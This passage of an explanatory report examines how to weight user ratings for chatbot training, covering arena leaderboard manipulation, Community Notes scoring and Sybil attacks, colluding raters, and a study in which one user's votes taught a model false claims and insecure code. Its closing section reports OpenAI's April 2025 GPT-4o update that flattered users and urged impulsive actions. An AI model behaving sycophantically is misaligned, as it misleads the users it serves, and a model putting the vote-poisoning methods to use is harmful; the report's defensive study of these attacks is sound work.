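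The results for particular languages may be exaggerated. Fleisig and colleagues included any language with at least 20 votes, chose the one where each model ranked highest, and added copies of the existing votes. With so few votes, a model can rank first partly by luck, and copying the votes amplifies the effect of that luck. New votes from Hungarian speakers might not have raised a model's rank as much. But when they repeated the test with broad categories such as maths and creativity, models still rose by up to 14 places, so the basic finding doesn't depend on rare languages.

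No score of individual honesty can detect this, because everyone involved is honest. An expert who checked the votes one at a time would agree with them. The ranking goes wrong because the mix of prompts no longer resembles what people normally ask. A method like am-ELO might give these voters a low θ, since their votes contradict the overall ranking, but it would then do the same to Hungarian speakers who had never heard of the campaign.

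Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of added votes needed to move a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the number of existing votes. An effect that takes 500 added votes on a leaderboard with 100,000 would take about 25,000 on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has five million.

### Defences for arenas

Most defences make voting more expensive instead of trying to judge the votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena, which already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences, mostly for preparation. Logins and voting limits raise this cost because the attacker then needs many accounts. At the time, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings.

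Huang, Nasr and colleagues also tested whether hostile voters could be detected by how unusual their votes were. The method caught attackers who voted at random when their favoured model was absent, but missed those who voted like typical visitors in those cases. Publishing a slightly falsified leaderboard made the second group easier to catch, because they copied its errors, but it also misinformed everyone else.

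To counter selectively chosen prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of votes in one group can't dominate. They didn't test this, but they did test a defence against another trick, in which someone enters copies of other models that the favoured model tends to beat. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models cut the trick's largest gain from 15 places to eight, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

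### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes raters disagree about politics as well as quality, so X displays a note only if enough people with different points of view find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly requires agreement between people who have disagreed on past notes.

X publishes its formula. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the prediction for rater u and note n is:

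rating = c + a(u) + h(n) + f(u)·g(n)

Here c is a constant, a(u) is how generous the rater is, and h(n) is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f, by the note's slant, g, so it is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings by finding the single dimension that best explains who agrees with whom. In practice, this dimension is mostly political orientation. The basic requirement for displaying a note is an h of at least 0.40.

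The algorithm fits the formula by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty as 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for slant. Because slant has the lower penalty, the algorithm attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint and the remainder to the note's helpfulness.

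A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5, and c + a(u) is 0.4 for everyone. If we hold the raters' values fixed and solve for the note's, we get these scores:

| Ratings from the first camp | Ratings from the second camp | Share "helpful" | Score, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful | 10 not helpful | 50% | 0.09 |
| 30 helpful | 10 not helpful | 75% | 0.11 |
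| 30 helpful | none | 100% | 0.25 |
| 10 helpful | 10 helpful | 100% | 0.52 |

Tripling the support from one camp hardly changes the score, and even unanimous support from one camp isn't enough. Only the last note passes.

X also gives each rater a helpfulness score. According to Community Notes' *contributor scores*, a 2024 copy of X's documentation, the algorithm scores notes twice, and the second round includes only people with at least ten ratings and a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. Truong and colleagues say this requires about two-thirds of a person's ratings to match the algorithm's outcome. The cutoff gives each person a crude reliability weight of one or zero, based on their agreement with the result.

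### How well it finds good notes

Community Notes has many people rate the same note. By June 2025, 1.15 million people had rated 1.87 million notes, an average of 71 ratings per note. Yet X had displayed only about 8% of notes by early 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* calculates that raters supply 908 ratings for each successful human-written note and 304 for each successful AI-written note.

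Truong and colleagues cite studies that found the displayed notes generally accurate, but also one that found 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. This was partly deliberate. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer, quotes the system's designers as saying they would rather miss good notes than display bad ones. A developer filtering training data might accept the same tradeoff, since discarding ratings does little harm when there are plenty. But the discarded ratings would be concentrated on contested subjects, where they may be most useful for training.

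Nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes, so Truong and colleagues ran X's Community Notes code on simulated ones. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm displayed all but 1.3% of the helpful notes. A second simulation matched the pattern of real ratings, in which each person rates a tiny fraction of notes. Even with no hostile raters, the algorithm failed to display at least a third of the helpful notes, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in generosity. The second simulation also used a wider range of note quality, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference. Still, its notes had about 92 ratings each, far more than any chatbot answer gets.

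### What a public reputation does to raters

In September 2022, X began to tie raters' standing to whether their ratings matched a note's final outcome, and newcomers had to earn a good enough record before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared real ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

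Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people began to rate strategically, matching the outcome they expected instead of saying what they thought. That is plausible, but Twitter (now X) also got a new owner in October 2022, and the programme was growing quickly at the time. People who had been active before the change shifted more than newcomers, which fits the strategic explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

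A chatbot developer could avoid this effect by keeping reliability scores private. Users who don't know a score exists can't adjust their ratings to improve it, but secrecy is harder to defend if the score determines whose preferences shape the model.

### Whether reliability is a stable trait

The best evidence that real people differ in reliability comes from a proposed improvement to X's algorithm. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add a multiplier ρ (rho) for each rater:

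rating = c + a(u) + ρ(u)·h(n) + f(u)·g(n)

A rater's ρ is high when their ratings closely follow a note's quality and near zero when they respond only to its politics. ρ serves the same purpose as θ in am-ELO, except that the formula first removes the effect of viewpoint.

Goyal and colleagues used 45 million real ratings of political notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. They randomly split each person's ratings in half, estimated that person's sensitivity from each half, and checked whether the two estimates agreed.

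| Ratings per person | People | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| 20–50 | 137,551 | 0.33 |
| 50–100 | 76,434 | 0.50 |
| 100–200 | 49,024 | 0.64 |
| 200–500 | 32,387 | 0.78 |
| 500 or more | 14,935 | 0.89 |

If everyone were equally sensitive, the correlations should be about zero. Controlling for viewpoint reduced the overall correlation only from 0.41 to 0.39, so the estimates don't simply reflect politics. In the first row, each half contains only 10 to 25 ratings. The standard correction for halving a test raises 0.33 to about 0.49 for the full history, so roughly half of the variation in these people's scores is stable and the rest is noise. The scores are too uncertain to justify banning anyone, but reliable enough to adjust weights a little.

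Most adjustments were small. The median rater kept almost exactly the standard weight, and only about one in a hundred fell below half of it. The new method still needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the old one to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to the method's own later estimate, once more ratings had arrived. A method that settled quickly on a wrong answer would therefore also score well.

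A rater's ρ can be stable without reflecting competence. It measures how closely the rater follows the quality that the whole crowd's ratings imply, so someone who avoids a common mistake can get a low ρ in both halves of their data.

### Predictable raters and good raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different weight, meant to protect people who disagree with the majority. It counts people more when their ratings vary less around the formula's predictions. In their tests, this improved predictions of new ratings.

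Goyal and colleagues argue that weighting raters by how well the formula predicts their ratings rewards the wrong people. Someone who marks every note helpful is perfectly predictable, because the formula's generosity term explains all their ratings, but they provide no information about any note. A strict partisan is nearly as predictable. When Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights from the real ratings, the weights rose sharply as raters' views became more extreme. Moderates with more complicated opinions fitted the formula less well and got less weight.

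Goyal and colleagues have the better argument on this point. Both findings can be true, since giving more weight to predictable people may well improve predictions. But a developer wants to know which answer is good, and a method's accuracy at predicting clicks is a poor guide to that. For example, a user who gives everything a thumbs up would be the most predictable user on the platform, but their ratings wouldn't help the developer tell good answers from bad ones.

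### When raters work together

Reputation filters work best against bad raters who are few and act alone. Truong and colleagues added simulated raters who marked down every note they believed to be helpful. X's reputation filter removed most of them as long as they made up less than about 10% of all raters. At around 12%, they changed so many outcomes that their ratings agreed with the results, and the filter stopped removing them. The algorithm then displayed no helpful notes. Groups that targeted only one side's notes could suppress nearly all of them with 5% to 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were, without affecting the other side's notes.

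Agreement across viewpoints can also be faked. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X staff, examined the basic formula without X's other safeguards. The formula infers a person's viewpoint from their past ratings, so accounts controlled by one person or group (Sybil accounts) can pass for people who disagree. With the viewpoints that simulated accounts achieved, fewer than ten added ratings would lift 7.0% of below-median notes over the threshold. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts.

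The multiplier ρ helps less against coordinated groups than against isolated bad raters. In Goyal and colleagues' simulations, it distinguished honest raters from those who voted at random, by party or always "helpful" with an AUC of about 0.96. But when groups of raters who had earned their reputations with real ratings attacked particular notes together, ρ reduced the change in those notes' scores by only 8% to 39% compared with the standard formula.

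X has since added a check that doesn't depend on reputation. It asks some contributors to rate a note, calculates a separate score from the ratings it requested, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Accounts can therefore no longer decide the result just by choosing to rate a note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if an attacker's accounts each had a 1% chance of being asked, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes.

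### What private chats can borrow

Arena methods apply most directly to the side-by-side comparisons that chatbot companies already run. A company that tests several versions of its model could fit am-ELO to its own users' votes, because the same versions appear in many comparisons even when the answers are all different. Cai and Li's design is the simplest case, an arena with two models and a known winner. Both methods assume that the gap between two models is the same for everyone's prompts.

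The viewpoint term from Community Notes would be valuable if a developer could estimate it. Nadia's taste for blunt answers could then become part of her f instead of counting as an error. But the algorithm learns a note's slant from dozens of ratings, and a private answer has only one, so a developer would have to predict each answer's helpfulness and slant from its text. Selvam and colleagues did this for notes with moderate accuracy, using a small model trained on notes with known scores. For chats, annotators could supply the training examples by rating the same answers, and the developer could then apply the predictions to end users. None of these studies tried this, and chatbot answers vary far more than one- or two-sentence notes about news.

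The Community Notes requirement that raters with different viewpoints agree doesn't transfer to chat feedback, because a developer can't show one person's conversation about an illness to other people and wait for them to agree. The figures for rater stability may not transfer either. Community Notes contributors signed up to evaluate other people's claims and knew that their record mattered, whereas someone who taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down when leaving a chat may be much less consistent.

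X's practice of requesting ratings is easier to adapt. A developer could pick accounts at random, ask their owners to rate the latest answer they received, and compare these ratings with the ones that users volunteer. If a group were honestly rating thousands of answers to one carefully chosen kind of prompt, that kind of prompt would make up a much larger share of the volunteered ratings than of the requested ones, even if no single account looked dishonest.

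## Malicious and coordinated users

Competence models infer users' reliability from patterns of agreement between their labels. Careless users make mistakes at random, but malicious users can control which of their labels are false, when they submit them and who else submits the same ones. As a result, they can often get a good reliability score and still do damage.

### Constant and part-time liars

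Users who always pick the worse answer are the easiest malicious users to handle. The Dawid–Skene model estimates their accuracy as near zero and in effect reverses their labels, as do RE-PO and models that allow a negative β or θ. Cai and Li's filter drops them instead.

Dropping a user who appears to lie is usually wiser than reversing their votes. Someone who clicks at random gets three or fewer out of ten ratings right 17% of the time, so many apparent liars with short histories are only careless. On questions of taste, an apparent liar may just have unusual preferences.

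Users who lie only some of the time do more harm because their honest ratings increase the weight given to their lies. Suppose a user is always right except when lying, and the developer estimates their accuracy exactly. The total weight of their lies in 100 ratings is then the number of lies multiplied by the log-odds weight of each.

| Share of ratings that are lies | Estimated accuracy | Weight per rating | Total weight of the lies |
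|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.39 | 27.7 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 | 16.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The total peaks when about 22% of ratings are lies. At 50%, the estimate is the same as for someone who flips a coin.

The estimated accuracy is correct in every row, but the model wrongly treats errors as random across answers. If the user in the third row uses all twenty lies on answers about one drug, each lie counts towards the wrong dose with a weight of 1.39. A separate score for each subject would reveal this only if the developer defined the subjects narrowly enough and had enough ratings in each.

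### Users who earn trust and then spend it

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes workers who label the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random. A malicious user can also start with accurate ratings, then switch to lying. A reliability estimate that averages over the user's whole history responds slowly to this change. If someone gets 45 of their first 50 ratings right and then only lies, their average accuracy stays at or above 50% until the 41st lie.

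A running average responds faster. If each new rating replaces a tenth of the old estimate, the same user falls below 50% after six lies. But this estimate is only about as precise as an average over 19 ratings, however long the user's history. Both calculations assume that the developer can tell that the new ratings are wrong.

Because developers train in batches, they can wait until a batch is complete, estimate a user's reliability from the most recent votes, and give less weight to lies the user has already submitted.

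### When liars outnumber honest raters

Suppose two honest people and three colluding accounts rate the same ten answers. Each honest person is right on nine of them. The colluders give the wrong label on all ten, so the majority vote is wrong every time.

EM starts from the majority vote, so it first estimates each colluder's accuracy at 100% and each honest person's at 10%. It then treats the honest people as usually wrong and reverses their labels. When both of them rate an answer as good, EM counts this as further evidence that the answer is bad. More rounds don't help, because this solution is the mirror image of the truth and fits the ratings exactly as well.

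Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if honest raters are perfect but no more than r of them label any one answer, then more than r colluders who mislabel everything will make both majority vote and EM wrong on every answer. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) reports that even quite inaccurate estimates of workers' reputations improved the results, but that methods that infer all the labels jointly could perform extremely badly against adversaries.

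Colluders can also hide by lying less often. Suppose the three accounts rate 100 answers and lie about only ten, while the two honest people are right about all of them. EM would estimate the colluders' accuracy at 100% and the honest people's at 90%. If the developer had experts check ten answers at random, they would have a 33% chance of missing every answer the colluders lied about.

### Reputation scores for adversarial raters

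Jagabathula and colleagues propose two reputation scores that don't assume any particular pattern of lying. Both use only the answers that received conflicting labels. The "soft" score gives each side of a conflict one penalty point, split evenly among the raters on that side. Each rater's score is their average penalty. When most raters are honest, a dissenter shares the point with fewer people and so receives a larger penalty.

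If two honest raters and three colluders take opposite sides on each answer, splitting one penalty point equally among the raters on each side penalizes the honest raters more. Each honest rater receives half a point, while each colluder receives a third. The "hard" score instead assigns each side's whole point to one rater, spreads these penalties across raters as evenly as possible, and adds up each rater's penalties rather than averaging them.

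For example, suppose 12 honest people each rate five of 30 answers, so that each answer has two honest raters. Three colluders mislabel all 30 answers. The colluders split 30 points among themselves, ten each, while the honest people split another 30, only two or three each. The hard score therefore identifies the colluders, even though they won every vote.

The penalty works because the colluders had to rate so many answers. If the attacker used 18 accounts that rated five answers each, every answer would still have three false labels, but each account would collect only one or two penalty points, and the honest raters would have worse scores. An honest person who rates many answers with conflicting labels also risks a high penalty.

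On five datasets of real crowdworkers' labels, using these scores to remove up to ten workers improved the accuracy of six standard methods by 9.8% on average. This shows that workers with odd labelling patterns are common enough to be worth removing, but the removed workers weren't known to be attackers.

The soft score needs more than a bare majority of honest raters, even when the other raters give every answer the same label. The share of honest raters multiplied by their average accuracy must exceed one half, so if honest raters are right 70% of the time, they must make up more than 71% of all raters. The required share rises when most answers are good, because people who always click thumbs up are then usually right.

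No method can fully protect against collusion without outside information. Jagabathula and colleagues show that k colluders can imitate k honest raters so closely that no method can tell the two groups apart from the labels alone. If the same two people are the only honest raters of 100 answers, two colluders can make any method that uses only the labels misjudge at least 50 of the answers in the worst case.

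Private chats offer some protection because strangers can't rate the answers another person receives, so colluders can't directly outvote an honest user. They have to hold their own conversations and hope the model generalises from them.

### SafetyMix and the value of tracking users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a developer can filter out trolls when each message has only one label. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, simulated users each labelled about ten real messages written by crowdworkers as safe or unsafe. Each training set had only 200 messages, so it represented about 20 users. Half were "helpers" who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls.

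The main filters checked labels against a model's predictions. The researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and compared its predictions with the labels in the remaining part. They could then remove single examples whose labels disagreed with the classifier, all the examples from users whose labels disagreed too often, or both. A softer method, PURR, scored each example partly by how trustworthy the same user's other examples looked.

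The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes.

| Method | No trolls | Flip 80% of labels | Label at random | Mark everything safe | Submit hard unsafe text marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
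| Remove users and examples | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| PURR | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Against trolls who flipped most labels, the combined method cut the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal achieved. Ju and colleagues' conclusion that tracking users works best holds for the combined method, but removing whole users did worse than removing single examples because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels.

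Ten labels per user can be enough because these trolls were blatant. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, it will agree with a helper on 80% of labels and with one of these trolls on 32%. A rule that kept everyone who matched the classifier at least six times out of ten would keep 97% of helpers and 6% of trolls, but also 38% of people who click at random.

No filter worked against the last type of troll. These trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, such as threats without swear words, and marked them all safe. Ordinary training had an error of 21%, while the user-level methods had errors of 28% to 38%. The helpers in this test wrote only ordinary messages, so the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the hard kind. A classifier trained on this data has no way to learn that the hard messages are unsafe, and may learn from the trolls that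 they are safe.

Poor detection explains why removing single examples failed. Only 29% of the examples that method flagged came from trolls, and it found only 12% of all troll examples. Poor detection doesn't explain the result of removing whole users. According to the paper's detection figures, everything that method flagged came from trolls, and it found 63% of their examples, yet the error nearly doubled, which Ju and colleagues don't explain.

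SafetyMix is a small, old test with simulated trolls, and its classifier was tiny by current standards. A stronger classifier might recognise the hard messages without learning from users. But the same failure could occur wherever only attackers supply examples of a certain kind of message, which is likely for obscure topics.

### What BlenderBot 3's real users did

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to the American public in 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that users of the smaller version liked 3.4% of its messages and disliked about 3.2%. The researchers then had three crowdworkers judge a sample of the rated messages, and counted a message as disliked if any of the three disliked it.

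By this rule, the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The figure for likes is less informative, because the crowdworkers' own errors could explain nearly all of the 30% disagreement. If each crowdworker wrongly disliked one good message in ten, and their mistakes were independent, 27% of good messages would get at least one dislike. The remaining 21% of users' dislikes were for messages that none of the three crowdworkers disliked. Some of those users may have been trolls, but others may have known better than a stranger what they wanted from the conversation.

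Crowdworkers also rated the users' own messages, judging 31% of them bad and 42% of the bad ones rude or inappropriate. Users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more.

Ju and colleagues used 527 of these messages, from 81 conversations, to test their approach on real people. An existing safety classifier scored each message. Combining that score with the average score of the same user's other messages identified bad messages better than using the message's score alone.

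This supports the idea that trolls are repeat offenders, but the test detected only bad messages, so it doesn't show whether trolls also rate dishonestly. A person may insult a chatbot for fun and still click thumbs down only on poor answers, while a careful attacker has good reason to be polite.

### Planting false claims with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what one attacker with an ordinary user's access could teach a model that trains on feedback. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but cannot write the answers or access the training data or the company's systems.

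The researchers simulated the resulting feedback logs and used them to train open models with 7 billion parameters. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, and the rest came from a public preference dataset. They mostly used KTO, a training method related to DPO that can learn from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

| Target | Question format | Before | After |
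|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | Two choices | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | Two choices | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | not reported | 60% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities wouldn't have revealed the attack.

The two-choice results should be interpreted cautiously because a model that had only become unsure would pick the false option half the time. The false claims rarely appeared in answers to open questions. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them from the attacker, the model reverted to its original answers. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and training only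 had to make it do so more often.

With DPO, the effect was much weaker, at about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although the paper calls it comparable. The vulnerability is therefore real, but the evidence is stronger for changing a model's habits than for implanting facts.

The most worrying result came from the financial news test, where 100 malicious examples diluted among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the malicious examples because it is about other things. Nobody has shown that this holds for the millions of ratings a large company collects, but if it does, the number of malicious votes matters more than their share of the total.

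Hillel and colleagues didn't test any reliability estimate against this attack. RE-PO would probably do badly because nobody else votes on the invented animal. The model would learn the claim from the attacker's consistent votes and begin to predict them, so RE-PO would raise the attacker's estimated reliability. Splitting users into halves, as described earlier, would prevent this unless the attacker had accounts in both.

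### Guarantees from a small trusted set

In theory, a developer who supplies some ratings of their own doesn't need most raters to be honest. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a crowd in which only a share α of raters is reliable. The others can rate however they like, collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The goal is to select a share β of the items whose average quality is no more than ε below that of the true best share β.

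The method depends on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are better, which makes them one large group with similar opinions. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The developer rates a few random items, compares each group's opinions with those ratings, and trusts the group that matches best.

Two raters have seldom judged the same items, so the algorithm can't group raters by comparing them directly. Instead, it fills in a table of which items each rater would put at the top, while keeping the number of distinct patterns in the table small. Reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the developer, as long as they rank items in about the same order.

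The developer's own ratings are essential when honest raters are a minority. Without those ratings, attackers could mimic the honest group's rating patterns but with the items shuffled, and the data would not show which group to believe.

Leaving out constant factors, the number of ratings required is:

from each rater: 1 / (β·α³·ε⁴)

from the developer: ln(1/(α·β·ε)) / (β·ε²)

The number of ratings needed from the developer and from each rater doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. But if 20% of raters are reliable, the developer wants the best half of the items, and ε is 0.1, the formulas give about 900 ratings from the developer and 2.5 million from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the second number is probably higher than necessary. The result shows that an honest majority isn't essential, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

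The guarantee also covers only average quality, so with an ε of 0.1, attackers could get a few chosen answers completely wrong without violating it. And it requires the platform to assign items at random, with many raters for each item, which private chats don't provide.

Part of the method still applies to chatbots. The developer rates items only after everyone else has finished, so attackers can't adapt to the check. A chatbot company could likewise wait until the votes are in, group accounts that vote alike on similar answers, and have experts check a random sample from each large group, though no proof covers this version.

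### Why cheap accounts weaken any reputation

One attacker can also pose as many users. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proved several limits on how well a computer network can prevent this without a central authority. If the network makes each newcomer complete a demanding task, a party with a hundred times the minimum resources can create a hundred identities. If newcomers don't all do the task at the same time, one party can complete it repeatedly. If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of fake members can vouch for any number of others.

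A chatbot company is a central authority, so it can require more of its users than a network without one can. But the second result still applies to any test that users pass once per account, such as a CAPTCHA at sign-up. An attacker can pass it every day for a year and keep all the accounts.

A system can also tolerate fewer attackers when each one runs multiple accounts. If a filter works while up to 10% of accounts are hostile, and each attacker runs 20 accounts, the filter will fail once about 0.5% of users are attackers.

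Easy name changes also harm honest users. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a community in which strangers meet in pairs. Both gain 1 if they cooperate, and neither gains anything if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. When people can't change their names, the community can sustain almost full cooperation by punishing recent cheats. When people can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so the community has to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, badly enough to deter this.

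Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues" and calculate what it costs. If a share α of members leaves each period and new people replace them, the average gain per meeting falls from 1 to:

1 − α / (2 − α)

The community loses about 5% of the possible gain at 10% turnover and about 14% at 25%, and honest newcomers bear this loss. It can be proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes or a few are malicious.

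### What the defences cost honest newcomers

A chatbot company can ignore an account's first ratings. It can also cap how many ratings from one account count. An attacker might want 200 false ratings to count, the number used in most of Hillel and colleagues' tests.

| Rule | What the attacker needs | Ratings that count from an honest user who gives 5 | From one who gives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 1 account, 200 ratings | 5 | 100 |
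| Count at most 10 per account | 20 accounts, 200 ratings | 5 | 10 |
| Ignore the first 20 | 1 account, 220 ratings | 0 | 80 |
| Ignore the first 20, then count 10 | 20 accounts, 600 ratings | 0 | 10 |

A cap on each account's influence doesn't affect newcomers, and it stops a single account from doing much damage after it has earned trust. Its main drawback is that it limits heavy users, some of whom may be the best raters. It also gives attackers a reason to spread their votes across many accounts, so its protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

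A waiting period does little on its own in this example and excludes most honest people. In the Chatbot Arena data described earlier, hardly any addresses had reached 50 votes. An excluded user loses less than a newcomer in Friedman and Resnick's model, because the chatbot still answers their questions, but the developer loses more because the remaining feedback comes mostly from enthusiasts. As a compromise, the developer could store a new account's ratings and count them later if the account builds a good record, but many honest users will never return often enough to build one.

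Identity checks directly limit how many accounts one person can create. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks. In practice, someone has to verify each person by hand or face to face, which is expensive, and also detect lost and stolen identities. Payment is a weaker check. Jagabathula and colleagues note that paid crowdsourcing is harder to flood with fake workers because each one needs a bank account or credit card. This check doesn't cover most people who rate a free chatbot, because they haven't provided either.

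Charging for accounts has a similar problem to charging for entry in Friedman and Resnick's model. A fee high enough to deter a rich attacker also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. Identity checks may also drive away people who want to ask anonymously about an illness or an abusive partner.

Friedman and Resnick propose a way to keep some anonymity. A trusted intermediary would verify each person and certify one permanent pseudonym for them in each community. The intermediary could use a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so it couldn't connect the pseudonym to the person. Ford and Strauss suggest using in-person events to give each person only one such pseudonym. A chatbot user's conversations, linked by the pseudonym, might still identify them.

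A company could require verification only from people who want their ratings to carry full weight. Unverified and new accounts could share a fixed quota, such as 5% of the total training weight on each topic. An attacker with a thousand of these accounts could then never exceed 5%, and honest newcomers would still have some influence. But the fake accounts would reduce the honest users' share of the quota. If nine in ten of the accounts sharing the quota were fake and all accounts voted equally often, the honest ones would have half a percent of the total weight.

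## Mistakes that most users share

The most damaging errors in user feedback may come from people who are honest, attentive and acting alone. If most of them misjudge an answer because of the same features, their ratings agree, and a competence model mistakenly gives them high scores for skill. The few users who notice the problem disagree with the majority and get low scores.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose half of all answers are good, and ten raters, each right 70% of the time, all call one answer good. If their mistakes are independent, each rating multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the odds that the answer is good are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If the ten always err together, the other nine ratings add no information to the first, and the odds are only 7 to 3.

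Real crowds fall somewhere in between. Suppose the raters judge most answers independently, but on a share c of answers they all react to the same feature and give the same label, which is right 70% of the time. The odds are then:

[0.7c + (1 − c)·0.7¹⁰] / [0.3c + (1 − c)·0.3¹⁰]

| Share of answers that everyone judges alike | Odds that ten agreeing raters are right |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 to 1 |
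| 0.1% | 95 to 1 |
| 1% | 12 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 to 1 |
| All | 2.3 to 1 |

Even a little dependence between raters has a large effect, because ten independent raters would all be wrong about the same answer only six times in a million. Adding raters can make a unanimous vote less convincing. With c at 1%, the odds that twenty agreeing raters are right are only 2.6 to 1. Twenty independent raters would hardly ever be unanimous, so a unanimous vote probably means that they all reacted to the same thing.

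### How the best raters get the worst scores

Suppose the worse answer is more convincing in 30% of preference pairs. Most users pick the better answer in 90% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of these deceptive ones. A few users check the facts and are right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair. With many ratings per pair, EM will treat the majority's choice as the truth.

| | Most users | Users who check |
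|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer | 69% | 90% |
| Agrees with the majority | 87% | 66% |
| Log-odds weight from true accuracy | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| Log-odds weight from agreement | 1.90 | 0.66 |

The users who check should get nearly three times the weight of the others, but they get about a third as much. A developer who removed the lowest-scoring users would start with the ones who check. Collecting more ratings would make the scores more precise, but they would still be wrong.

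In private chats, methods such as RE-PO will have the same problem if the model they use as a judge learns to prefer the convincing answers.

### Models that allow dependent errors

Several models relax the independence assumption. Like GLAD, the model in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) accounts for each item's difficulty, which explains some shared errors. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) gives every combination of worker and question its own parameter. A worker answers each question at most once, so estimating these parameters requires further assumptions about how they are related.

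Other models group raters into communities. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes earlier work in which members of a community have similar error rates. But similar error rates don't imply shared errors, since two people can each be wrong about 30% of answers without ever being wrong about the same one.

We can again count unknowns to see how much data a model of shared errors needs. With R raters, giving each pair two correlations, one for good answers and one for bad, adds R(R − 1) unknowns.

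| Raters per answer | Observable quantities | Unknowns if independent | Unknowns with correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

The developer therefore needs at least five people rating the same answers.

In the example above, a flexible enough model could detect that a small group of users disagrees with the majority on a particular kind of pair. But even unlimited ratings can't establish whether the group is checking facts, shares an unusual taste, or consists of Sybil accounts, because the ratings could look identical in all three cases.

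As with the trusted set described earlier, a few expert checks on the disputed pairs can settle this. Checking random pairs is much less efficient. If a shared mistake affects 1% of pairs, a hundred random checks will miss it 37% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 may be a real case of this kind. OpenAI said the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday.

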